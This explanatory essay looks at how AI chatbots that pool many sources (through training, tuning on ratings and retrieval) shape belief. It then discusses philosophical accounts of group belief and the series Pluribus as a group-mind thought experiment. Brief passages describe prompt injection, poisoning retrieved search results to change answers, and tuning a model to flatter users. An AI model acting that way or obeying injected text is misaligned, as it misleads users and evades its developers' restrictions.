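# How AI systems that pool knowledge from many sources affect what people believe

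## How AI systems pool what many people have written

A large language model is a computer program that produces text a word or part of a word at a time, following patterns extracted from a very large body of writing. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best-known chat program that runs on such a model; Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are others. When someone asks one of them whether a medicine is safe in pregnancy, or why a war began, the reply draws on contributions from many people, though it reads like the work of a single well-informed writer. These contributors include the people who wrote the text on which the developer trained the model, the people the developer paid to judge its answers, and often the people who wrote web pages that the program looked up before answering. An AI system whose answers draw in this way on what many people have said is called an aggregator.

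Belief formation is the process by which a person comes to hold a belief, grows more or less sure of it, or gives it up. Much of it depends on testimony, which means accepting something because somebody else said or wrote it. People know their own date of birth this way, for example. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a position paper from Google, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) start from the observation that nobody has the time or ability to master every subject, so people rely on scientists and journalists, and increasingly on AI systems that act as intermediaries between them and those sources. Some philosophers deny that an AI system has the justified beliefs or communicative intentions of a human speaker, which would make it doubtful that its output counts as testimony. Marchal and colleagues set that dispute aside and ask how the systems affect their users.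 At the least, an aggregator passes on other people's testimony and changes it in the process.

### Training on text

Developers first train a model on books, websites, forums and computer code. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and training adjusts the model to give the actual next word a higher probability. After enough repetitions, the model's numerical parameters hold a great deal of information about the world, which users can get by asking questions.

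In an idealised case, training a language model on text whose writers disagree makes it reproduce the split among them. Suppose 70% of the passages that answer a question give answer A and 30% give answer B, and nothing in the surrounding text helps to tell the two groups apart. The usual training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what the author wrote. If the model gives A probability q and B probability 1 − q, its average penalty is −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q), which is smallest when q is 0.7, the share of passages that give A.

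The answer users see depends on how the program picks from those probabilities. If it samples in proportion, about seven of every ten people who ask will get A and three will get B. If it always picks the most likely answer, all ten get A. Developers can choose a point in between with a setting called temperature (T). The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. If each answer is a single word, T = 1 leaves the split at 70 to 30, T = 0.5 produces A 84% of the time, and B's share approaches zero as T does.

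Proportional sampling isn't obviously better for the person asking, even though it sounds fairer. Three users in ten receive B without learning that most writers reject it, and the other seven receive A without learning that anyone objects. The disagreement is visible only when answers are compared across users. A developer can also train a model to describe the split ("most writers say A, a sizeable minority B"). How much variety real systems preserve has to be measured.

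An AI model learns only from people whose writing its developer collected. By default, someone with a thousand forum posts counts about a thousand times as much as someone with one, and a text that appears on 500 sites can count 500 times. Developers remove many duplicates, filter out pages they think are poor and repeat material they think is good, so the real weights depend partly on editorial choices that outsiders can rarely check. The Max Planck Society's *How can we make the best possible use of large language models* summarises work by a team of 28 psychologists and computer scientists led by Jason Burton. The team asks developers to disclose their training data for this kind of reason. Burton worries that models trained on online text may leave minority views out of their answers, and that readers will take the omission for agreement.

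Training also strips most statements of their author and date. A claim from 2012 and its correction from 2024 adjust the same parameters, and the model usually keeps no record of what it learned from each document.

### Tuning on human ratings

After this training, a model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers tune it. People write examples of good answers for it to imitate, and then other people compare pairs of its outputs and mark the better one. A second model learns from these comparisons to give higher scores to outputs that people are likely to prefer, and the developer adjusts the language model towards outputs that score well.

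This draws on far fewer people than training does, and they follow instructions that the developer wrote. Marchal and colleagues mention a newer variant in which another language model does the judging, using a written list of criteria, so the judgments mainly reflect the views of the people who wrote the list.

Tuning a model on people's ratings can enlarge a majority. Suppose the earlier model, which gives A 70% of the time, is tuned on ratings from people who also prefer A 70% of the time when comparing it with B. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn paired comparisons into scores, the gap between the two scores is then the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A common tuning method rewards high scores and penalizes moving away from the original model, with β setting the strength of the penalty. The optimal tuned model multiplies each answer's original probability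 by e raised to the power (score/β), and then rescales. This changes the odds on A from 7/3 to (7/3) raised to the power 1 + 1/β. With β = 1, the tuned model gives A 84% of the time. With a weaker penalty, β = 0.25, it gives A 98.6% of the time, so B appears in only about one answer in seventy, although 30% of the writers and 30% of the raters favored it.

Real tuning is more complicated than this calculation. Raters reward clarity and tone as well as content, and if they are instructed to prefer answers that mention both sides, tuning will restore dissent that plain sampling would hide. But the calculation does show a more general problem, double counting, which means treating the same evidence as new each time it comes back through another source. Many of the raters who prefer A will have learned it from the same articles the developer used to train the model, yet the procedure counts their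 preference as new support. The ratings also leave out the raters' reasons, so an expert's judgment is recorded the same way as a guess.

### Retrieval

Retrieval means looking up documents when a user asks a question and using them in the answer. The program sends a query to a search engine and copies text from some of the results into the model's input, and the model writes a reply from that text. Early versions of ChatGPT could not do this, and answered questions about recent events with a remark about the training date. OpenAI's Adam Fry told Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI*, that nobody understood the remark. ChatGPT now searches the web for many questions about people and places, and for health and finance questions where an out-of-date answer could do harm.

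When an AI system answers from a web search, the answer draws on the people who wrote the few pages that the search returned. The search engine weights the pages first by ranking them, and the language model then weights them again, by a process that Marchal and colleagues describe as largely opaque when the pages conflict. If a program drew five pages at random from a web where 70% of pages supported A and 30% supported B, about one answer in six (0.7 to the fifth power, or 17%) would rest on no page that supported B. Ranking is not random, however. It may place a careful review by a health agency above a hundred blogs, or fill all five places with copies of one news agency's story. Anyone who can get a misleading page into the results can also change the answer without altering the model.

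Training discards each page's author and date, but a program that retrieves pages can show both beside a link. This helps only readers who follow the link. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that, across 27 countries and territories, 9% of people used chatbots for news and 4% of all respondents said they always or often clicked through to the original. So somewhat under half of the users say they do this regularly, and people tend to overstate such habits. Those who click through are more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they want to verify the news or find out more about its source.

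### When agreement is evidence

Sources are independent to the degree that their errors are unrelated. Two witnesses who saw an accident from different corners are fairly independent, unlike two people who read the same report of it. Suppose that 70 of 100 web pages support A, but 65 of those 70 rewrite a single press release. A then has six separate sources. If the other 30 pages support B and were written by 30 people who each looked into the matter themselves, B has five times as many sources as A, but an aggregator that counts pages will still favour A.

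The same caution applies to asking a second chatbot. Marchal and colleagues point out that developers train many models on overlapping data towards similar goals, so two systems that agree may share one mistake. They also cite an estimate that about 9% of US news articles are now wholly or partly AI-generated, so a page that a chatbot retrieves as a human source may have been written by AI. Some newer research tools check a finding against several pages before reporting it, but how useful this is depends on how independent the pages are.

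A forecaster is calibrated if their stated confidence matches how often they are right, so about 70% of the claims they hold with 70% confidence come true. The share of sources that support an answer can differ from the probability that the answer is right. Suppose 70% of writers favour the same answer on each of a thousand questions, and a system reports 70% confidence in the majority's answer every time. The system is underconfident if the majority is right on 900 of the questions and overconfident if it is right on 500. Converting the share of writers into a probability requires knowing how often similar majorities are right on that kind of question.

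### Encyclopedias, search engines and polls

Older institutions also pool what many people know, and each gives the reader something that a chatbot's answer tends to lack. Wikipedia shows every reader the same article, with footnotes and a public edit history, so readers can trace a sentence they doubt or edit it if they object. A classic search engine returns a list of separate documents and leaves the user to weigh them. An opinion poll picks respondents to represent a known population, counts each of them in a stated way, and publishes the split with a date. An AI aggregator writes one continuous answer, which may differ from the answer it gives the next person, and the user doesn't know which sources it pooled or how it weighted them. But it can address questions that no encyclopedia article covers and no pollster has asked, and it will answer follow-up questions. AI aggregators also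 draw on the older institutions, which is why Burton's team worry that people will stop contributing to Wikipedia, or to the programmers' question site Stack Overflow, once a chatbot answers in their place.

### How many people use these systems

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the company's developer conference on 29 September 2026 that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week, according to Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026). Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) gives "more than 1.2 billion" after a briefing on 2 December. These are the company's own counts, and its account of the growth is imprecise. In November, Fry was still saying that the rise from 1 billion to 1.2 billion had happened in the past two months, although Altman had already announced the higher figure in September. Rivals publish monthly figures, which are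 higher than weekly figures for the same product. The Polish news report *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*, from TVN24, lists a billion monthly users for Google's Gemini app and, as of autumn 2025, more than a billion for Meta AI.

Weekly users include people who want a poem or a piece of code, so surveys are more informative about belief. About half of U.S. adults used AI chatbots in February 2026, compared with a third in 2024, though the wording of the question changed in between (Pew Research Center, *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots*, 2026). In the same survey, about a quarter used them daily (Pew Research Center, *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily*, 2026). About four in ten American adults use chatbots to search for information, and 13% use them to get news (Pew Research Center, 2026). More people encounter an aggregator without opening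 a chatbot, since 60% said they read the AI-written summaries at the top of search results (Pew Research Center, *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries*, 2026).

News is a smaller use worldwide. The survey behind the Reuters Institute (2026) report on digital news covered almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, and 10% of them used chatbots for news in a given week, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 1% called a chatbot their main source. Among those who use chatbots for news, a third ask them to assess how reliable a news source is, so chatbots can influence which sources people trust as well as relay what those sources report. Users are more likely than non-users to trust news from chatbots (44% versus 17%), but the survey can't show whether using chatbots builds trust or trust leads people to use them.

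Fry also claims that ChatGPT handles about one-fifth as many search-like queries as Google. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says* notes that he did not say which Google figure he used, or what period or regions it covered. It also cites data from Ahrefs, which tracks web traffic, showing that Google sent 24.74% of the visits to 118,671 sites in October and ChatGPT sent 0.36%. If both figures are roughly right, a ChatGPT search produces about a fourteenth as many visits to the underlying pages as a Google search. The two sources define things differently and the ratio could be well off, but a gap that large suggests that for most questions people read ChatGPT's answer without visiting the underlying pages.

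### Four questions about belief

The most direct question is how aggregators change the way people form beliefs. Experiments can isolate how a conversation with a chatbot changes a person's opinion, and measurements of models in use show which answers people receive. Neither method follows a society for decades, so researchers also build formal models of the feedback loop in which people learn from a system and its developer then retrains it on what they write.

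Whether an aggregator could make a persuasive view immune to challenge is a separate question from whether it could entrench one. A view is entrenched if it stays dominant even though good evidence against it exists and people voice that evidence. Philosophical argument can help answer whether any view could be immune in the strict sense, while formal models can only show under which assumptions a false view persists.

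Philosophers and novelists wrote about minds made of many people well before chatbots existed. Comparing an AI aggregator with those group minds raises the question of whether it has a view of its own or only a blend of other people's. Fiction is not evidence about real systems, but a story can describe what a shared mind would gain and lose, in enough detail for readers to dispute it.

The remaining question is how breadth of knowledge compares with quality of judgement. Breadth is how many sources and subjects a system draws on. Quality of judgement is how well a system or person weighs the available information, as measured by accuracy and calibration. Theorems give exact conditions under which more sources bring a group closer to the truth. Forecasting contests test the question on events that have not happened yet, so no source can already contain the answer.

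## What philosophers mean by a group's belief, and whether an AI system has one

People often say that a group believes something, such as that a jury believes a witness or a central bank believes inflation will fall. Philosophers disagree about what makes such statements true, and their answers bear on two questions about AI systems that pool knowledge. One is whether the people whose writing went into a chatbot's answer hold a belief as a group, which the chatbot then reports. The other is whether the AI system itself holds a belief, as some philosophers think a company can. The answer could be yes to one question and no to the other.

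### Counting the members

On the simplest account, a group believes something if and only if all or most of its members believe it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* attributes this view to the British philosopher Anthony Quinton. It is called "summative" because it adds up individual beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology*, it appeals to philosophers who are uneasy about treating a group as having a mind of its own, since on this view a sentence about the group's belief just summarises facts about its members.

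The philosopher Margaret Gilbert argued in *Modelling collective belief* (1987) that people ascribe beliefs to groups without meaning that most members hold them. A hiring committee split between two favourites may settle on a third candidate, and colleagues will then say the committee thinks she is the best, even if no member does. A belief that most members hold also isn't necessarily the group's belief. Nearly everyone in a chess club believes that Paris is in France, but it would be odd to call this a belief of the club.

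If the summative account were right, an aggregator could report a group's belief as an opinion poll does, without holding the belief itself. But it would do so poorly, because nobody has fixed who the group's members are, and what people write can differ from what they believe. Novelists, advertisers and students sitting exams all write sentences they may not accept, and some authors have since changed their minds or died. If 60% of the pages about a food supplement recommend it, and sellers wrote half of those recommendations, the 60% is a poor guide to how many people think the supplement works. A chatbot can do better when it retrieves a proper survey, of doctors for example, but then it is repeating a pollster's count.

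### Agreeing to speak as one

Gilbert's own account bases group belief on commitment rather than on how many members hold the belief. *Joint Commitment* (Gilbert, 2015) starts with a single person's decision. Sophia decides to have lunch at Cafe Rosso, absent-mindedly walks the other way, and then criticises herself for it. Her decision bound her, although she could have cancelled it at any time by changing her mind. In a joint commitment, two or more people bind themselves together. Each openly expresses readiness to be committed, and it is common knowledge among them that all have done so. After that, by default, nobody can cancel the commitment alone.

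On Gilbert's account, a group believes something when its members are jointly committed to believing it "as a body", which means imitating a single believer in what they say and do. In her example, Betty and Joe are jointly committed to believing that Joe is a brilliant mathematician. If Joe tells Betty that he is about to prove an important theorem, she must not look amazed or make a cutting remark, and he has the standing to rebuke her if she does. Gilbert denies that such a commitment creates a new centre of consciousness, so her account doesn't require the members' minds to merge.

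But Betty might keep her side of the commitment while privately thinking Joe is mediocre, and critics have focused on this possibility. Wray (2001), in *Collective belief and acceptance*, argues that Gilbert has described acceptance, an attitude that a group adopts as a means to its goals, rather than belief. Jennifer Lackey, whose 2021 account of group belief is discussed below, adds that people can have many reasons for a joint commitment, some of which have nothing to do with what the group believes. For example, the directors of a tobacco company could agree to maintain that smoking is harmless when all of them know it isn't. *Joint Commitment and Collective Belief* contains a possible fix, in which the members commit themselves to the claim as true, and not merely to doing something as a body.

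The writers behind an aggregator don't satisfy any of these versions. Someone who posted advice about sourdough in 2009 never expressed readiness to believe anything jointly with the millions of other people whose writing is in the training text, and mostly doesn't know who they are. If she posts the opposite advice tomorrow, no other contributor can accuse her of breaking a shared commitment. Having contributed also doesn't give her the standing to demand that the chatbot answer differently. The paid raters did agree to compare answers under their employer's instructions, but that is a commitment to a task, not to any claim about the world.

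The developer's staff are better candidates. Suppose the people who write a company's rules for its chatbot openly agree that it should tell users vaccines don't cause autism, and they regard this as the company's position. Gilbert's conditions seem to be met, and the chatbot states a group belief when it gives that answer. But the group is a few dozen employees, not the public from whose writing the model learned to talk about vaccines.

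### The discursive dilemma

Suppose the contributors did form a proper group. There would still be a problem in getting from their separate judgements to one set of judgements that makes sense. Lawyers noticed it in courts with several judges. In a contract case, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract (P) and the defendant did something that would breach a contract of that kind (Q). Three judges vote:

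| | P: valid contract | Q: breach | P and Q: liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

None of the judges has made a mistake in logic, yet the majority accepts P, accepts Q, and rejects "P and Q". In this situation, known as the discursive dilemma, the defendant loses if the court votes on the two premises and draws the conclusion from them, but wins if it votes directly on liability.

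List and Pettit (2002) also give a starker case in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*. Three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety guard. Each accepts two of the following claims and rejects the third: the danger is serious, the guard would work, and the loss of pay is bearable. Each rejects a different claim, so every claim has the support of two employees, but all three employees oppose the sacrifice. If the company reasoned from the claims that the majority accepts, it would conclude that the sacrifice should be made, even though none of its employees thinks so.

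One might hope that some cleverer voting rule would avoid this. List and Pettit prove that a large family of rules can't. They assume that every member's judgements are complete (for each proposition, the member accepts either it or its negation), consistent, and closed under deduction (the member accepts whatever follows from the rest). They then set three conditions on the rule:

- Universal domain: it works for any combination of such judgements that the members might bring.
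- Anonymity: it doesn't matter who holds which judgements.
- Systematicity: the group's verdict on a proposition depends only on the members' verdicts on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

No rule that satisfies all three always gives the group judgements that are complete, consistent and closed under deduction.

This is because, given anonymity and systematicity, the group's verdict on a proposition can depend only on how many members accept it. In the table, P, Q and the negation of "P and Q" each have two supporters, so the group must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting all three is contradictory. If the group rejects all three, it has rejected the negation of "P and Q", so by completeness it must accept "P and Q". But "P and Q" implies P, which the group has rejected. For any larger odd number of judges, we can add pairs in which one judge accepts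 both P and Q and the other rejects both. The three totals stay equal, so the same argument applies. For an even number, suppose half the judges accept both P and Q and half reject both. Then "P and Q" has exactly as much support as its negation, so the group must accept both or neither.

### What this means for matching the commonest answer

Suppose developers train a system to give the most common answer to each question taken separately. If 40% of writers accept both P and Q, 30% accept only P, and 30% accept only Q, the system will tell users that P is true and that Q is true, since 70% of writers accept each. But it will answer no to users who ask whether both are true, since 60% of writers would say no. Someone who asked it all three questions in separate conversations would get a set of answers that no writer holds.

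Sampling each answer in proportion to how many writers gave it doesn't solve this problem. If the system draws its three answers independently, they are consistent with one another only about half the time (0.196 + 0.126 + 0.126 + 0.054 = 50.2%).

Within one conversation, the system can take its earlier answers into account. A model might learn which answers tend to go together and give the most common one, given its earlier answers. If the user first asks whether P is true, the model answers yes, because 70% of writers accept P. If the user then asks about Q, it answers yes again, because 40 of those 70 also accept Q, and it then has to say that both are true. But if the user starts by asking whether both are true, the model answers no, because only 40% of writers accept both, and it must then deny at least one of P and Q to stay consistent. Each conversation is coherent, but the model's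 answers depend on which question the user asks first.

List and Pettit describe the ways real groups avoid the theorem's result, each of which gives up one of its conditions. The one just described resembles what they call the priority strategy, in which a group votes on some propositions and derives the rest. A court can agree beforehand to give the premises priority. But List and Pettit point out that nothing about a proposition marks it as a premise, and that one person's premise is often another's conclusion. In a chat, the user decides which propositions take priority without knowing it.

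Alternatively, a group can give up anonymity and adopt all of one person's judgements. Giving some people more weight isn't enough. If the 40/30/30 split described three writers whose texts the developer weights unequally, the contradiction would remain. The developer's rules for its chatbot are closer to the authority List and Pettit have in mind, because they can settle a conflict regardless of which side the writers favour. In the cases List and Pettit describe, though, members can usually appeal against a decision, and shareholders can revolt against their directors. People who wrote web pages have no comparable body to appeal to.

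A group can also avoid inconsistent majority judgements if its members' disagreements follow a certain pattern. Suppose there is an odd number of members, and they can stand in a single line so that, for every proposition, all its supporters are on one side and all its opponents on the other. Majority voting then reproduces the judgements of the person in the middle, which are consistent. Opinions on a single left–right issue may fit this pattern. Opinions across the whole web surely don't, though a developer can bring the training text closer to it by filtering out pages.

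Or the group can decline to answer some questions. It is guaranteed to be consistent if it endorses only what more than (k − 1)/k of its members accept, where k is the number of propositions, counting each proposition and its negation as one. With three propositions, the threshold is two-thirds. In the 40/30/30 case, the group accepts P and Q, which have 70% each, and takes no position on whether both are true. With a thousand propositions, the threshold is 99.9%, and people ask chatbots about far more than a thousand things. A system that applied this rule to all of them together could endorse almost nothing on any disputed subject.

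The theorem covers only yes-or-no judgements. A system that reported percentages (70% for P, 70% for Q, 40% for both P and Q) would not contradict itself, but a court would still have to decide how to rule. Some philosophers also think logical consistency is too much to ask of a group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes work by Briggs and colleagues, who define a weaker standard of coherence and show that majority voting among consistent people always meets it.

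Chatbots don't have to contradict themselves. Training rewards a model for predicting whole passages, in which people connect one claim with another, so its answer to one question can depend on what writers said about others. This violates systematicity, so the theorem doesn't apply. But a system that stays consistent on every combination of views must sometimes contradict most of its sources on some question. Its defenders therefore can't say in general both that it only repeats what most people say and that it holds a coherent position.

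This is also roughly why List and Pettit came to think of some groups as agents with attitudes of their own. They describe a political party that promises lower taxes in January and higher defence spending in June, each time by majority vote. When members vote in September on whether to cut other spending, another majority vote could contradict the first two, so the party has to take its record into account or revise it. A party has minutes and journalists to remind it, but a chatbot that starts each conversation afresh has no record of what it told the last person. Any consistency between users must come from its training and instructions.

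### The reasons behind the belief

The accounts so far depend only on members' verdicts or commitments, but Lackey's also depends on their reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that a group believes something if and only if a significant percentage of its operative members believe it and the grounds of their beliefs, added together, are not substantively incoherent. Suppose two inspectors believe that a bridge is safe, one because engineers replaced the cables last year, and the other because the original cables are still in place and have never failed. Their grounds contradict each other, so on Lackey's account they don't believe as a group that the bridge is safe.

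Her test for whether a group's belief is justified is stricter. The belief is justified only if the claim would still be sufficiently probable after the members disclosed all the relevant evidence, discussed it rationally, as their duties require, and added anything new to their existing grounds. One member who knows something decisive against the claim can therefore undo the justification of a belief that everyone else shares.

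Aggregators do badly here. A model can absorb the sentence "the bridge is safe" from both inspectors and become more confident with each, although their reports should make a reader suspicious. No one holds the discussion that would reveal the single press release behind the 65 rewritten web pages. A research tool that retrieves the underlying inspection reports and compares them could do some of this checking, and Lackey's test usefully describes what such a tool should do. A contributor with decisive evidence can publish it, but a system that doesn't recognise it as decisive will give it only the weight of one more page.

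Other accounts are easier for an AI system to satisfy. Alvin Goldman, an American philosopher, held that a group's belief is justified if it comes from a process that takes in members' beliefs and reliably produces true group beliefs when the members' beliefs are justified. Majority voting could qualify, and so in principle could a well-tuned aggregator, if the people it learned from had good grounds for their beliefs. Alexander Bird's "distributed model" doesn't require any member to believe the conclusion. Some people gather information, others coordinate it, and the group completes a task too large for any individual. Bird regards this as normal in science. A hospital team that used an AI system to combine scans, blood tests and case notes would fit his description fairly well. The public web fits it less well, because the writers weren't gathering information for a shared task.

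Even in the hospital, the AI system may not be a member of the team. In a master's thesis, *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, DuVall (2026) argues that language models can't contribute to a group's understanding, partly because a contributor would have to recognise that it depends on the others. On that view, the system is closer to the scanner, a tool the team uses, than to the radiologist.

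### Technology, transmitter or agent

It is hard, then, to find a group belief for the chatbot to report, except perhaps the developer's. Whether the system has a view of its own is a separate dispute.

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, think the question of whether an AI system has beliefs rests on a misconception. They compare language models with market prices. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, they describe a price as a summary of more economic facts than any buyer could take in. If a flooded mine raises the price of copper, a manufacturer knows to use less of it without hearing about the flood. Nobody supposes that the price believes copper is scarce. Election results and government statistics are also lossy summaries, which leave out many details that can't be recovered from them. A language model summarizes written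 culture in this way, and unlike a library catalogue it can also rework the material, for example by turning ornate prose into plain prose. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing with thousands of earlier applicants through a machine, and the chatbot's personality is a character in a story, like Peter Rabbit.

Farrell and colleagues say that language models only sample and generate text, have no conception of truth and falsity, and won't gain one by being made larger. Agents, by contrast, perceive a changing world, revise their understanding of it as evidence comes in, and set themselves new goals. Shalizi (2025), one of Farrell's coauthors, describes the models more as a new form of information retrieval than as minds.

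This explains well why readers forget the contributors, but it is a weaker argument that the system can't also be an agent, because the list of social technologies includes state bureaucracies, which many social scientists treat as agents. Part of the argument also concerns what AI systems could do in early 2025. A year later, Marchal and colleagues were describing systems that browse the web, carry out tasks with many steps and act for users with little supervision. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, two of the original four, have not softened their view. In *AI as Social Technology*, a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call it a category error to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They add that someone with access to both the model and its training text can trace an output back to individual authors. If developers allowed this routinely,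 contributors would at least know which answers to contest.

Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, grants the systems somewhat more. Philosophers called reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually yields true beliefs, whether or not the believer can explain it. Internalists want the believer to have access to the reasons. Hila thinks language models come close to the reliabilist standard but don't meet the internalist one. They pass on information that people justified earlier, but they don't grasp the justification. Hila allows that a person may rely on such a source while continuing to check its reliability, but worries that people who get correct answers easily will stop learning the reasons, until too few people are able to check the answers.

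The description fits a chatbot that gives the boiling point of ethanol, but it fits less well when the system combines sources. In the safety guard case, a system that built its answer from the majority's premises would recommend a sacrifice that no employee had endorsed, so nobody would have worked out the basis for that recommendation in advance. Reliability also varies by subject, and no general argument can establish it.

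Marchal and colleagues call AI systems epistemic agents, or at least expect them to become so. They distinguish narrow epistemic agency, the ability to reflect on and change one's own beliefs, from broad epistemic agency, the ability to change what others know or how they weigh evidence. They leave open whether AI systems have the narrow kind. Their definition covers anything that pursues goals such as knowledge or the avoidance of error, without sustained human input, and actively shapes the information around it. A program that spends hours researching a question and publishes a report could qualify, but a chatbot that answers one question and stops probably doesn't.

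This may be all that matters to a regulator who cares about effects. But the definition doesn't entirely avoid belief, because Marchal and colleagues also explain agency in general as acting to achieve goals in light of one's beliefs about the environment. On that account, calling a system an agent implies that it has such beliefs.

*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) addresses the question that Marchal and colleagues set aside. List defines an intentional agent as something that has states representing how things are, states representing how it would like them to be, and the capacity to act on both. A standard example is a person who wants tea, believes there is some in the kitchen and goes to get it. He argues that firms and states also qualify, because economists and political scientists can't explain their behaviour without ascribing beliefs and goals to them. If we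 need a property to explain something, we have a provisional reason to think the property is real, as with gravity. People who happen to be walking down the same street don't qualify as a group agent, because treating them as one explains nothing. List even suggests that group agency is a special case of artificial intelligence.

On this test, the writers of the training text seem like the people on the street, because the organisation is in the company and the program. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, one could decide whether the program has beliefs by asking whether ascribing them helps to predict what it does. Suppose most web pages repeat a myth about food poisoning. If counting pages is the best way to predict a chatbot's answer, ascribing beliefs to it doesn't improve the prediction. But if the chatbot rejects the myth however people phrase the question, and plans a menu accordingly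 when asked, we can predict more by ascribing to it the belief that the myth is false than by counting pages. A system whose verdict on liability changes with the order of the questions would do poorly on Dennett's test.

A sceptic can reply that a thing doesn't necessarily have beliefs just because we can predict its behaviour by assuming it does, and List himself claims only a provisional justification. He also treats weaker systems as advanced tools. Still, his description is the easiest of the four to check against behaviour, and it allows a system to have beliefs on some subjects but not others.

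### How far definitions go

Some of the disagreement is about words. For instance, whether AI output counts as testimony depends on whether one keeps the usual definition, which requires an intention to communicate, or changes it. In a master's thesis, *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) argues that changing the definition doesn't help much with the questions people face, such as which of two chatbots to trust. Bell proposes treating the system as if it were a human witness for the purpose of a particular argument, then checking that it has the features that argument relies on.

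A specialist's record can be a reason to follow her advice, and an AI system can have a record too. Believing a friend because he has given his word depends instead on his being answerable for it. Some philosophers think anyone who testifies must bear that responsibility, so they deny that AI output is testimony. DuVall reaches a similar distinction by another route, and concludes that a language model can be a credible expert in limited circumstances but not a credible ordinary witness.

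Reasoning of this kind can show that scattered writers have made no joint commitment, or that no rule of the kind List and Pettit describe is safe from contradiction, and better models won't change either result. But we have to question a given chatbot and mark its answers to learn how often it accepts P and accepts Q but rejects "P and Q", or whether its record on drug interactions is good enough to rely on.

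## Group minds in fiction as thought experiments

A novelist can stipulate that a billion people share one mind, without the argument that a philosopher of group belief would need. Readers can then ask what that mind would be good at and who could correct it. Writers have used the idea for about a century. The earliest known use of the term "group mind" in science fiction is in Olaf Stapledon's *Last and First Men* (1930), and most of the early examples are sinister.

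Writers of stories about group minds, like philosophers devising thought experiments, change one feature of a situation and work out what follows. A story can also expose an assumption readers didn't know they were making, for example that a mind that knew everything would also know what to do. But it can't show how likely an outcome is, because the writer chose the outcome.

### A hive mind that wants to please

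In Vince Gilligan's television series *Pluribus* (2025), a virus joins almost everyone on Earth into a single contented mind. Thirteen people are immune. One of them, the novelist Carol Sturka, can ask any passer-by a question and get an answer that draws on everything the joined people know. The Others, as the series calls them, apparently can't lie to her, and they want her to be happy. When she sarcastically asks for a hand grenade, they bring her a live one, which injures the woman who delivered it. When she asks whether they would give her an atom bomb too, they say yes.

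The Others hand Carol the grenade because they want to please her, even though they know everything that explosives experts know. Gilligan's idea for the series began with this wish to please. He recalls in an interview with Sepinwall (2026), *The View over Vince Gilligan’s Shoulder*, that he first wondered what it would be like if everybody were suddenly nice to him, and later chose a hive mind to explain why they would be. Chatbot developers worked in the opposite order, first pooling people's writing and then tuning the models on ratings of their answers. Pooled knowledge and eagerness to please don't require each other, since a hive mind could be rude, and a developer could tune a model to flatter its users whatever text it had learned from.

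Hoel (2025), in *Pluribus and Our Age of Hive Minds*, imagines Carol standing in the hot sun while the Others warn her of heat exhaustion, with the authority of every doctor on Earth. Before the virus, agreement among a million doctors would have been strong evidence, to the extent that they had examined patients and checked one another's work separately. Once the virus has joined their minds, they hold a single opinion. The Others keep what the doctors had learned, but no separate doctor remains who could catch a mistake about Carol's symptoms.

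Only the immune can disagree with the Others, and most of them don't want to. The Others cater to their wishes, and a majority of the immune vote to leave Carol out of their video calls. But her anger sends the Others into seizures. One outburst kills 11 million people, according to SlashFilm's *Why Pluribus Creator Vince Gilligan Wanted A Different Name*.

In Esquire's *Vince Gilligan Talks About His Four-Season Plan for Pluribus* (2026), Gilligan gives a practical reason for the seizures, which is that one character facing seven billion needs "a few more tools in her toolbox". They may not be meant as a claim that enforced harmony is fragile. He also told Sepinwall that you can't make a television show about someone who is happy. Stories need trouble, so the number of fictional group minds that turn out badly is not evidence of how a real one would turn out.

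### Is *Pluribus* about chatbots?

Many viewers think *Pluribus* is an allegory for AI. Siegler (2025), in *'Pluribus' as AI Allegory*, lists the similarities he noticed in the first four episodes. The virus uploads everyone's knowledge without their consent, and the Others give answers that seem true but are often bland, always with a smile and some flattery. He also compares one scene to prompt injection, in which someone gets around a model's restrictions by slipping instructions into the text it reads. In that scene, Carol secretly puts a truth drug into a woman's drip, hoping to get an answer that the Others have refused to give. Gerlsbeck Premet (2026), in *The End of the ‘I’*, sees anxiety about generative AI in the way the hive absorbs people's ideas and work into a giant store of data.

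Other critics connect the series to the internet. Hoel calls a language model a kind of hive mind, but he mostly treats the series as an exaggeration of life on social media. In *The Benign Zombies of Pluribus*, an essay for the Hastings Center, the bioethicist Jonathan Moreno also suspects that the series is a comment on the internet, although people online, unlike the hive mind in the series, don't feel one another's suffering.

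Gilligan told Esquire that he came up with the story nearly ten years ago, before ChatGPT existed, so he can't have been thinking about it. He added that he probably noticed some resonance when ChatGPT came out. Gizmodo's *Pluribus May Not Be About AI But Vince Gilligan Hates It Regardless* reports that he had told Polygon he would never use AI, and that he won't argue with viewers who connect the show to it. The AI reading was still popular enough in August 2026 that an interviewer asked the show's star, Rhea Seehorn, about it, according to Esquire's *Was Pluribus About AI?* (2026).

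Gilligan's statement is about what he intended, but the comparison could be accurate whether or not he intended it. It could also be loose, because a story in which a virus makes the whole world agree will fit a lot of events. People have asked him whether the series is about Covid, for example, although he had begun working out the plot before Covid arrived.

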